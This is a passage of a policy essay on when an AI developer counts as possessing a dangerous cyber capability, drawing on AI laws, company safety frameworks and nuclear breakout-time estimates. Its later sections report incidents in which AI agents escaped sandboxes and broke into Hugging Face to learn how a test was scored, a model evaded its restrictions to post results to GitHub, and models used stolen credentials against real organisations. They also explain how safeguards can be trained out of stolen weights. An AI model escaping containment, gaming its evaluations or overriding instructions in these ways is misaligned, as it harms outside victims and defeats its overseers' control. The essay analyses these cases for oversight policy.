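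New York's law has almost the same definitions. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives its effective date as 1 January 2027. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, applies unusually early, since a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement. The statement must give the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts. The state office may ask for more, but it would not learn from the listed items what Larkfield's model could do.

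Both states therefore rely mainly on training size rather than release or demonstration. They can apply this test before anyone has tested a model, and in principle someone other than the developer can check the result. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to SB 53's definitions, the law requires it to consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered. But training size is only a rough guide to danger. Both laws could miss a small model with good cyber training, and they would cover a larger model that is useless for attacks.

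### The American vetting order

The executive order of June 2026 uses a capability trigger. It directs several agencies to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber skills, and it has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask for a decision while a model is still under development. They can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.

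Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using it to create a mandatory licence. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed one without statutory authority. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* nevertheless describes the benchmark as the foundation for a mandatory system, because it would let the government measure when a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. Kristian Stout, in ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), welcomed the voluntary approach but warned that it could become a form of gatekeeping.

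Later events gave some support to that warning. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to roughly 20 approved customers at the administration's request. The Center for American Progress argues that the government's use of export controls against Anthropic's models in the same month effectively turned the voluntary framework into a licensing system.

The new process also lacks the main advantage of a demonstration rule, which is that everyone can see where the line is. The administration finished the framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it had not been published. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that by mid-October the framework was still unpublished and it was unclear which models were covered. The Center for American Progress quotes a description of covered models as highly capable general-purpose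 models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones. If that is the working definition, coverage depends on how a model compares with its competitors, not on whether anyone has shown it to be dangerous. Larkfield could only find out whether its model qualified by asking.

| Rule | Triggering event | Is an unreleased model covered? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Placing a model on the market, or putting a system into service | In part. Research before release is exempt, and internal use of a model is disputed |
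| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Signing the code and having a model with systemic risk, or expecting to have one | Yes, for some testing and security duties |
| California's SB 53 | Starting to train a model above 10²⁶ operations; deployment, for the transparency report | Yes, for the safety framework, weight security and summaries of internal-use assessments |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California, plus a filing before a large developer may develop a model | Yes |
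| US executive order of June 2026 (voluntary) | The NSA director's decision that a model meets the cyber threshold | Yes, if the developer takes part |

A separate agreement between the White House and six technology companies has no release trigger. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. This accord is voluntary too, and Larkfield has not signed it.

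### If-then commitments

AI companies have built their own rules around if-then commitments. Under such a commitment, as a Carnegie Endowment primer describes it, a model with a certain capability must have certain protections, and the developer will delay release or development if it needs time to put them in place. The primer's main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The developer could release that model only in a form where even a determined user would reliably fail to get such help, and could store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that could not meet these conditions should not even keep the model.

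The example uses the demonstration version's trigger but attaches duties to storage, as the parts view would. It also appeals to people who disagree about how soon dangerous AI will arrive, because those who think it will come next year can expect protections by then, and those who think it never will have to accept little more than the cost of testing.

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed six capabilities that could serve as triggers. Two of them concern cyberattacks. One is the ability to dramatically improve the cyber operations of a state programme with moderate resources, and the other is the ability to greatly speed up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software flaws. He paired the triggers with "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests that are practical to run. A model might pass such a test and still fail in the real world,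 but testers would have no practical way left to find out. Karnofsky argued that when a model passes, developers should assume a strong possibility that it has the capability.

"Demonstrated" therefore means less than proven. The Carnegie primer goes further and recommends a buffer below the trigger. With a wide enough buffer, a developer could have obligations for a capability its model did not yet possess.

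### Three company frameworks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets some duties that start before release and others that start during development. Under the 2023 version, the company could not release a model that still scored "high" for risk after protections, and could not continue developing one that scored "critical". The April 2025 version kept a similar division, requiring adequate safeguards before deployment for a model with High capability, and also during development for one with Critical capability. It called for OpenAI to halt further development until the company had specified safeguards that met the Critical standard.

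This trigger requires a demonstrated capability, but it can apply to a model no customer has seen. OpenAI first used its top level, Critical, in September 2026, when it classified GPT-6 Astra at that level for cybersecurity. The rules may soon change, since Axios reported in August that OpenAI would rewrite them after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally required stricter security and stronger protection against misuse as its models became more capable. The company committed to pausing deployment or development if necessary to meet those standards. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy around safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the new version dropped the pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate, and that Anthropic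 would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A test that reveals a dangerous capability is therefore less likely to lead to a pause under the new policy.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" and divides its protections into security for model weights and safeguards for deployment. Under the 2024 version, the company would decide case by case which protections suited each level. If a model reached a threshold before suitable protections were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or take other steps such as more precise testing. The September 2025 version called for a safety review before the external launch of a model that had reached a critical level. For models that could greatly accelerate AI research, it extended this review to large-scale internal use.

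| Framework | Triggering event | Is an unreleased model covered? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | A model reaches High or Critical capability | Yes. High requires safeguards before release, and Critical requires them during development |
| Anthropic (February 2026) | Evidence of dangerous capability, with the response depending partly on competitors | Yes, but with a weaker commitment to pause |
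| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | A model reaches a critical capability level | Yes, for security, and for large-scale internal use of models that accelerate AI research |

None of these frameworks would treat Larkfield's holdings as a dangerous capability today, because nobody has tested them. If Larkfield had adopted one, it would have promised to test them. California's SB 53 gives such promises some legal force by requiring large developers to comply with their own published frameworks, with a maximum civil penalty of $1 million. But a developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it could move its threshold after an alarming test result.

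### Avoiding the test

A trigger based on demonstration gives developers a reason not to test their models. Suppose Larkfield's managers suspect that their base model would do well on the attack exercises. If they never run them, nobody will have demonstrated a capability, and the company will avoid having to guard it. A more careful competitor that ran the same exercises would take on new duties. The wording of SB 53 has a similar weakness. Developers must send the state summaries of "any assessment" of risk from internal use, so a company that had made no assessment would apparently have nothing to send.

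One reply is that a law can require the test. The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by simulating attacks on them, but only once the Act applies to the model. SB 53 instead requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it assesses whether its models have capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and then to do what it has described. Because the law does not set the tests, Larkfield could choose easy ones. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so Larkfield could not lawfully claim a clean result that it never obtained, but it could truthfully admit that it had run no cyber tests.

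In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case involving deliberate ignorance, the US Supreme Court held that people can count as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. An email from a Larkfield manager forbidding the security team to run the exercises, "in case they work", might meet that standard, but a company that had never got round to running them probably would not.

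Lawmakers could also reverse the burden of proof by presuming that any model above a certain size has a dangerous capability until its developer has tested it properly and found otherwise. Larkfield would then gain nothing by leaving its exercises unused. But developers of large, harmless models would have to pay for tests to prove their models harmless.

Someone other than the developer could run the tests, and would have less reason to avoid a bad result. Gold (2026) reported in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* that the three companies had agreed to share unreleased models with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that had already completed more than 40 evaluations. But these agreements are voluntary, so a company that prefers not to know its model's capabilities can decline.

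Something other than a demonstrated capability must trigger a duty to test, because the purpose of the test is to find such a capability. In its first framework, in 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models again whenever the effective computing behind them had grown sixfold, and after every three months of progress in further training. Regulators could use training size, as the American states do, or look at what else a developer holds. Larkfield's attack exercises and large fleet of chips would be good reasons to test its model before that of a company that makes translation software. In practice, the demonstration version depends on some of the same facts as the parts view, but only to decide which developers must be tested, which is a much milder consequence than calling them possessors.

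The harder question is how thorough the test should be. The Carnegie primer warns that a model may appear to lack a capability until better elicitation brings it out. OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol below its own risk threshold but likewise acknowledged that there could be unforeseen risks, especially if someone combined the model with other tools. A quick test of Larkfield's base model alone would therefore be weak evidence that Larkfield lacks a capability.

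A serious test would connect the model to the harness and the exercises, and might train it on them with the leased chips. Larkfield would then have assembled the capability in order to find out whether it could. If the test succeeded, the company would also hold new weights that were better at attacking networks than the old ones and just as easy to copy. It could run the test on isolated machines and delete the new weights afterwards, but its staff would still know how to repeat the work, and a second attempt would probably take less time.

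## The view that the time needed to finish is what counts

If Larkfield ran such a test successfully and then deleted the new weights, it would own nothing new. On the view that time is what counts, it would still have moved closer to possession, because a second attempt would be quicker. Possession is then a matter of degree, measured by breakout time, the time a holder would need to go from what it has now to a usable dangerous capability.

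A law based on this view could make duties stricter as breakout time gets shorter. A developer two years away from a working cyber weapon might have to file an annual report. At six months it might have to protect its weights against professional thieves, and at one month it might have to admit inspectors. If it was days away, the law could treat it as if it already had the weapon. These steps are an illustration, and none of the AI laws and company policies described above works this way.

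Such a law could exempt a hobbyist who has a model and a free harness but would need many years to get further, and still cover a company that stops just short of the last step. It would depend on someone being able to estimate the time needed to finish. Nuclear inspectors have used such estimates for decades.

### States that could build a bomb but have not

In Article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them. The treaty doesn't define "manufacture". Several members enrich uranium or separate plutonium under international inspection, and other governments don't treat this alone as making a weapon. Specialists use the term "nuclear latency" for the position of a state that could build a bomb but has not.

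As Ford argued in *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents* (2024), almost any reasonably sophisticated country could build nuclear weapons if it really wanted to, so countries differ in how close they are to having them. Japan holds tonnes of separated plutonium, and Germany belongs to a consortium that enriches uranium, but neither has a bomb.

Ford thinks a state can benefit from being close to having a nuclear weapon. He says Iran's closeness to one influenced President Biden, who opposed an Israeli strike on Iran's nuclear sites. If Ford is right, a state can gain some of the advantages of a bomb before it has one, which is a good reason to treat possession as a matter of degree.

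Ford, however, also considers which country has the latent capability. He is relaxed about Germany and alarmed about Iran, and he suggests that Japan's latency might usefully discourage Chinese aggression. A regulator taking this approach to AI companies would have to decide which of them to trust. A rule based only on breakout time would avoid that decision, but it would treat careful and reckless companies alike.

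### How the IAEA turns material into time

The IAEA concentrates on uranium and plutonium because getting weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes designing and assembling the weapon as relatively simple. An inspector who knows how much material a state has, and in what form, therefore knows a good deal about how close the state is to having a bomb.

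The agency's safeguards glossary first defines a significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material at which the IAEA cannot rule out the manufacture of a nuclear explosive. This amount is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), or 75 kg of uranium-235 contained in less enriched uranium. Each tonne of Japan's plutonium is therefore 125 significant quantities.

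Next, the agency estimates conversion time, the time needed to turn the material into the metal components of a bomb.

| Starting material | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days |
| Compounds of either, such as oxides, and unused mixtures or scrap | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20%, or thorium | 3–12 months |

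These estimates rest on the pessimistic assumptions that the state already has every plant it needs, has practised with dummy components, and has built and tested all the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. They leave out the time for moving the material and for final assembly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a version of the definition that also assumes the state has planned its actions to minimise the risk of discovery until it has made at least one device.

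The IAEA uses conversion time to decide how often to inspect. Metal that a state could turn into bomb components in ten days needs more frequent checks than uranium that would take most of a year. The agency also maps the routes by which a state could obtain weapons material, without judging whether the state intends to follow any of them. If AI inspectors worked this way, they would assess Larkfield by its breakout time, regardless of its innocent purpose.

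Even the nuclear figures are disputed. A paper published by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center repeats an earlier argument that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about one-eighth as large.

### The 2015 Iran deal and its aftermath

The nuclear deal that Iran reached with six world powers in 2015 applied breakout time to a whole country. Its designers aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. They limited how many centrifuges Iran could run, how far it could enrich uranium and how much enriched uranium it could hold. The enrichment limit was 3.67%, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, while a bomb needs about 90%. Iran had already promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build a weapon, and the limits were meant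 to slow any attempt. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the limits.

When Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. That contained up to 265 kg of uranium-235, or a little over ten significant quantities. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the stockpile could allow Iran to build as many as ten bombs, but that this did not mean Iran had one (*U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, Los Angeles Times, 2025).

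The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of June it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors from Iran. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) describes what it could still establish. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of the most enriched uranium before the war, so the agency had a good starting figure. Commercial satellite images showed damage at several sites and regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of this uranium. Inspectors had also visited the Bushehr power plant.

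The agency could not say how much enriched uranium Iran now had, what form it was in or where it was. It also could not count Iran's centrifuges, because in February 2021, more than four years before the bombing, Iran had stopped letting inspectors into the workshops that make them. Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan shortly before the attack, and the agency did not know the plant's exact location.

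Officials have had to rely on indirect signs. A Reuters story carried in Newsmax's *IAEA Report* (2026) reported that the agency and Western powers believed most of the highly enriched uranium was intact. In June Grossi spoke of a "widespread impression" that the stockpile had not moved, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. In October he said there was no indication that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged sites, Asharq Al-Awsat reported.

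The position had barely changed by November 2026. The agency told its members on 13 November that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reported that inspectors could not locate the 440.9 kg or another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. Iran had still not let anyone inspect the new plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Six days later, Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reported that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at Bushehr.

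To calculate Iran's breakout time, the IAEA would need to know how much material Iran can reach and how fast Iran can process it, and it no longer knows either. The IAEA counts uranium at 60% as highly enriched, so its table would give a time of one to three weeks for Iran's uranium compounds if Iran had working plants to convert them. If the plants are in ruins and the uranium is under rubble, the time could be much longer. Estimating breakout time therefore requires continuous access, which the holder can withdraw.

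### The condition for useful warning

Knowing that someone has started is useful only if there is still time to stop them. The condition is:

**breakout time > time to detect + time to respond**

Breakout time and the time to detect both start at the first step towards the weapon or capability. The time to respond starts when inspectors detect that step. If a state needs twelve months to finish and inspectors take one month to notice, other governments have eleven months to act.

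Iran's case shows how long a response can take. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the finding concerned Iran's failure to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. The agency's statute required the board to report the non-compliance to the UN Security Council. According to the UK government (2026), the board put off the report in June and September 2025 to give Iran time to change course, and passed up another opportunity in November. It voted to report Iran in September 2026, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions.

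That took 15 months, longer than the year that the 2015 deal was meant to provide. The board would presumably act faster if inspectors caught Iran rushing to build a bomb, since this finding concerned older activities and much of the delay was deliberate. Israel, however, attacked the day after the finding. Response time depends heavily on who responds and what they are prepared to do.

### A worked case for AI

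To apply the same condition to Larkfield, assume that turning its base model into a capable attacker would take another 10²³ operations of training, and that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, as in the earlier examples. A thousand chips would then perform 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and finish in 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days. Larkfield's full fleet of 20,000 would need about 3.5 hours.

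The chip speed is a reasonable guess for an H100, but the amount of training is much less certain because it depends on the model, the method and the task. The table shows how the result changes if the true amount is a hundred times smaller or larger. It includes a cluster of 16 chips, the limit Scher and colleagues suggest for chips outside monitored facilities. A cluster that small might not be able to train a large model at all.

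| Chips | 10²¹ operations | 10²³ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 days | 6 months | 50 years |
| 1,000 | 42 minutes | 2.9 days | 9.5 months |
| 20,000 | 2 minutes | 3.5 hours | 2 weeks |

If a monitor could check Larkfield's chip use once a day and have the power cut off within another day, detection and response would take up to two days. With 1,000 chips and 10²³ operations, that would leave less than a day to spare. With 20,000 chips, Larkfield would finish long before the first check. Monthly inspections would be too slow in both cases, as would quarterly reports like those California requires. Daily checks would also require a monitoring system that could recognise this kind of training, which is a separate technical problem.

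Besides doing the computing, Larkfield's staff would have to connect the harness to the exercises, prepare the training and deal with failed attempts. If that took two weeks, breakout time on the full fleet would rise from 3.5 hours to just over 14 days. But a monitor who could see only the chips would notice nothing during those two weeks, so detection would also take two weeks longer and there would be no more warning than before. To make use of the two weeks, inspectors would have to see the preparation, for example by reading the company's code or talking to its staff.

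On these assumptions Larkfield is very close to possession. It would be reasonable to require it to report its holdings, guard its weights and accept continuous monitoring. Punishing it would still be hard to justify, since it has a lawful use for everything it owns. The classification also assumes that further training could turn the base model into a capable attacker, which nobody has established. If no amount of training could do so, Larkfield could never break out and therefore has no breakout time.

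The result would change if Larkfield kept only 16 of its chips, because it would then be six months from finishing, even with the same weights. Under this view, a company could move into a milder category by ending a lease and return to the stricter one by renting again the next day. A sensible rule would therefore also count the chips a company could quickly obtain.

Breakout time also differs between holders. A thief with Larkfield's files and 16 chips might need six months, while a foreign intelligence service with its own data centre might need an afternoon. The duty to guard the weights should depend on how quickly the fastest likely thief could finish, even if the owner would be slow.

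### A proposal to set an AI pause by breakout time

The fullest application of this idea to AI so far is one author's forum post from September 2026, written quickly to appear before a summit between President Trump and President Xi. It proposes that governments pausing AI development should limit models according to how long a skilled, well-resourced team would need to build gravely dangerous AI starting from them, meaning AI that could either improve itself without human help or enable attacks with biological weapons. A model that is harmless in itself could still be over the limit if a rule-breaker could use it to reach dangerous AI too quickly.

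The post recommends a breakout time of at least two to three years. The author wants to be confident that the true figure is at least one year, and would rather have a three-year estimate that turned out to be one year than a one-year estimate that turned out to be four months. Governments could reach the target in different ways. Allowing a stronger model might give the same breakout time as allowing a weaker model and twice as many chips, though the post gives no calculation to support this.

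The author also believes that the industry is one to two years from AI that fully improves itself. That is already less than the target, so freezing development at its present level would be too late. The author's "gut instinct" is that developers should destroy the weights of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1.

Even that might not be enough. The post puts the best downloadable models six to eight months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and nobody can recall downloadable weights. If the leading companies deleted everything better, a rule-breaker could start from those models, 18 to 32 months from the danger point at the current pace. Eighteen months is too short even for a two-year target, and 32 months is still less than three years, so limits on chips would have to add the missing time. Deletion would also leave the engineers' knowledge intact. Ford makes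 the same point about nuclear disarmament, arguing that anyone rebuilding the weapons would find it much easier the second time.

### Progress that speeds itself up

Existing AI models help researchers build better ones, so the last part of the work may go faster than the part before it. The forum post contrasts this with uranium, where having half the material for a bomb does not help anyone enrich the other half. This slightly overstates the difference, because enrichment also gets easier as it proceeds, and going from 60% to 90% is a short technical step. But physicists can calculate how much easier enrichment gets, which nobody can do for AI research.

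A simple model gives a rough estimate of the error this could cause. Suppose the remaining work would take W months at today's pace, and the pace doubles every d months. The work would then take d × log₂(1 + 0.69W/d) months.

| Estimate at today's pace | Actual time if the pace doubles every year | Actual time if it doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 15 months | 11.5 months |
| 3 years | 19.5 months | 14 months |

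A three-year estimate would still leave more than a year at either rate, but a two-year estimate would leave just under a year at the faster one. This supports the upper end of the post's range. But acceleration hardly matters for Larkfield, whose remaining work might take hours or weeks. It matters most when a developer is far from the capability and governments expect to have years.

### Copies that reset the clock

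When a state diverts uranium, the uranium is missing from where it should be. The IAEA's glossary lists ways a state might hide the loss, such as replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies. Copying an AI model's weights leaves the original in place, so there is no loss to hide.

A copy can also shorten the recipient's breakout time from years to days. Suppose a small company has 1,000 chips but no strong model, and would need years to train one. If it obtained Larkfield's weights and exercises, its breakout time on the assumptions above would fall to 2.9 days of computing plus preparation. If Larkfield had already trained an attack model and the company got a copy that an employee had kept, it would only need to load and run it. Copies also make deletion hard to trust, because an inspector who watches Larkfield erase a file cannot easily establish that no other copy exists.

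Chips are a partial answer because nobody can copy them. The forum post proposes that if someone publishes weights above the permitted level, governments should reduce the number of chips that any one organisation may hold. That would slow further training by everyone who downloaded the weights. It would help much less if the published model were already dangerous, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

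### Estimates that nobody can make well

The IAEA knows roughly how much uranium a bomb requires, although experts have disagreed by a factor of eight. In Larkfield's case, the further training is assumed to need between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations, a factor of 10,000, and the true figure could lie outside that range. The best way to narrow the range would be to try the training, but that would assemble the capability, as a thorough test would.

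Supporters of the time view can reply that a regulator doesn't need an accurate estimate, only a figure that the true breakout time is unlikely to fall below. The IAEA's conversion times work like this, since they assume the state has already done everything else. A long margin can also make up for inspection failures. Baker found that early nuclear safeguards repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, but that in every such case the state abandoned its programme, or others discovered it, before it had a weapon. This was probably partly because nuclear work is slow.

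A two-year margin would cover anyone with 16 chips and a model as good as Larkfield's, because on the middle assumption that person is six months from finishing. If such a model were free to download, the rule would cover university departments and small businesses, which is the main objection to counting parts. A long margin is therefore easier to defend for a reporting duty than for an order to destroy weights. Under such an order, overestimating the danger would mean deleting a useful model that was never close to being a weapon.

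Limits also have to tighten as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, keeping the breakout time constant would mean cutting the permitted number of chips by two-thirds every year. The forum post acknowledges this need and says that if someone leaked a more efficient method, the authority overseeing a pause should consider ordering the destruction of models it had previously allowed.

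Companies would resist losing models and chips they had paid for, and an international board could take as long to lower a limit as the IAEA's board took to report Iran. Governments could shorten the delay by agreeing on a formula in advance, so that the limit fell automatically unless they voted to keep it. Baker recommends starting with an incomplete verification system that has the legal authority to close its gaps quickly once governments want to.

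The parties would also need to agree in advance on how to respond to a violation. With all 20,000 chips in use, Larkfield could finish the training before officials could arrange a meeting. Either the chips would have to stop automatically when they detected a prohibited run, or Larkfield would have to give up enough of them beforehand that officials would have time to act.

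## Whether an unreleased model can already do harm

Rules that take effect at release assume that a model does little harm to outsiders while its developer keeps it private. Between 20 and 30 July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several incidents in which models they were testing or using internally had acted on outside systems without permission. The companies' documents list the dates, the damage and the models involved, but don't always specify whether a model was already on sale.

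### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious incident began while OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which a model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure the most its models could do. It meant to keep the AI agents (copies of a model that use tools to work through tasks) away from the internet and from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

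OpenAI attributes most of this to a research model that it never intended to release and that only a few of its staff used. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part, but without the safeguards in the customer version. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and downloaded four private code repositories.

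Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators, from METR and the research group Redwood Research, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. The agents had already found a way to produce the right answers, but they expected the scoring program to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version did not check for this, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

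That investigation had limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI tools to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and gave the company the right to redact non-public information. They also did not check OpenAI's own report.

OpenAI was slow to realise what its models were doing. In late May, one internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym test, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these and other episodes as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't connect it to its own agents until 20 July, nine days after the break-in began.

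The model was probably more dangerous unreleased than it would have been as a public product. OpenAI later built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the software and standing instructions of the public ChatGPT product. OpenAI also believes that its monitoring of models' written reasoning, which it had not turned on for these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Both claims are OpenAI's own and were made after the break-in, but they suggest that releasing a model can add protections as well as give more people access to it.

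### A result posted to GitHub

A day before disclosing its part in the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI described a milder incident with another unreleased model in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The model was trained to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. A limited number of staff were using it internally. In one test, it worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a better method.

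The model's instructions were to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging system. It instead followed the contest's rules, which required entrants to post their results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. To do so, it spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment. Earlier models had given up at that point.

OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it. Several later record-breaking entries cited it, including one that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 produced. The harm was slight because only a useful training trick leaked, but OpenAI could not take it back. The company paused internal access, although no law required it to, and restored limited access after adding closer monitoring. It said it had seen no serious evasion in the several weeks since. Transformer calculated that OpenAI disclosed the incident at least ten weeks after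 it happened.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs, the earliest in April. The tests had fictional targets, and the models were told they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the tests.

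| Model | Released? | What it did | Did it stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes, but possibly after the tests | Took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data | No, although it recognised that the systems were real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Unveiled in June 2026, possibly after the test | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials taken from a security company | No, because it concluded that it was still in a simulation |
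| Internal research model | No | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Yes, once it concluded that the target was real |

Anthropic did not say whether it tested the first two models before or after releasing them, so only the third incident is a clear case of an unreleased model harming outsiders. The third model was also the only one to stop by itself. Anthropic cautions against drawing conclusions from the three incidents because they were not a controlled comparison.

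Anthropic considers the breaches closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models were doing the exercise they had been set. It also says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour. However, neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had detected anything, so the victims had little chance of protecting themselves. In a later assessment, Anthropic counted four incidents and said METR would investigate them independently.

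### Running models and stored models

In each of these incidents, people had given a model tools, computing power and a task, so the models were assembled, and at least three were undeployed. This is strong evidence against treating an unreleased model as harmless. A rule that counted only released capabilities would not have covered OpenAI's research model, even while its agents were inside Hugging Face's servers.

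The incidents are much weaker evidence that holding the parts amounts to possession. None began with a model in storage, and none came close to mass harm. They show that unreleased models can break into real companies, but they don't show that one could shut down a national power grid.

For Larkfield, the danger would start when it ran its attack exercises. OpenAI and Anthropic had both connected a capable model to exercises in breaking into computers, which Larkfield has not yet done. If Larkfield ran its first test on machines it wrongly believed were cut off from the internet, it could learn from the victim that it had a cyberattack capability.

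The exercises might not even be necessary. OpenAI's technical report traces the earliest sign of trouble to 8 May, when an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files it could not open. The agent tried and failed to break into an internal software service to get them. The model that posted to GitHub was not working on a security task either. Larkfield's coding assistant also combines a model with ordinary working tools, so the company could conceivably have assembled some cyber capability by accident. But OpenAI had trained its research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and Larkfield has given its base model no comparable training.

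### Theft of stored weights

A thief who steals a stored model can run it, and the developer's safeguards would not stop him for long. Many of them are separate programs that run on the developer's own service, and he could train away whatever caution the model itself had learned. He would have the same kind of files, and the same freedom to change them, as anyone who downloads a model whose weights are public. According to a Microsoft and Nvidia paper described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), anyone who holds such a model's weights can alter or remove its safety behaviour, and further training can weaken its protections without making it worse at its tasks. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, calls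 the safeguards on these models "effectively meaningless".

Keeping a model private protects it from distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. Distillation works only on a model that is answering questions, so a rival who wanted a model in storage would have to copy its weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported in September that US agencies had accused six China-based companies of distilling American models, including Claude and GPT, on a large scale.

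Much of the recent evidence on how hard that would be comes from OpenAI, and it isn't reassuring. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites five people familiar with the company's practices who said staff had raised concerns since before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Some employees argued that foreign governments could obtain sensitive information about OpenAI's technology fairly easily. Anyone who could see the company's code could also see the technical details of many of its projects. OpenAI replied that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in security. In August, an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, according to a person familiar with the change.

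These accounts are mostly about code and documents, and the people behind them are anonymous. The July incident is better evidence, because OpenAI investigated it and published the results. On 19 July, agents running a second unreleased model, a relative of the later GPT-6 Astra, gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. OpenAI's summary reports no theft of weights but lists tighter control of access to weights among the company's responses. An outside thief would have a harder start than these agents, which were already running on OpenAI's computers and were trying to pass a test, but might have more skill and patience.

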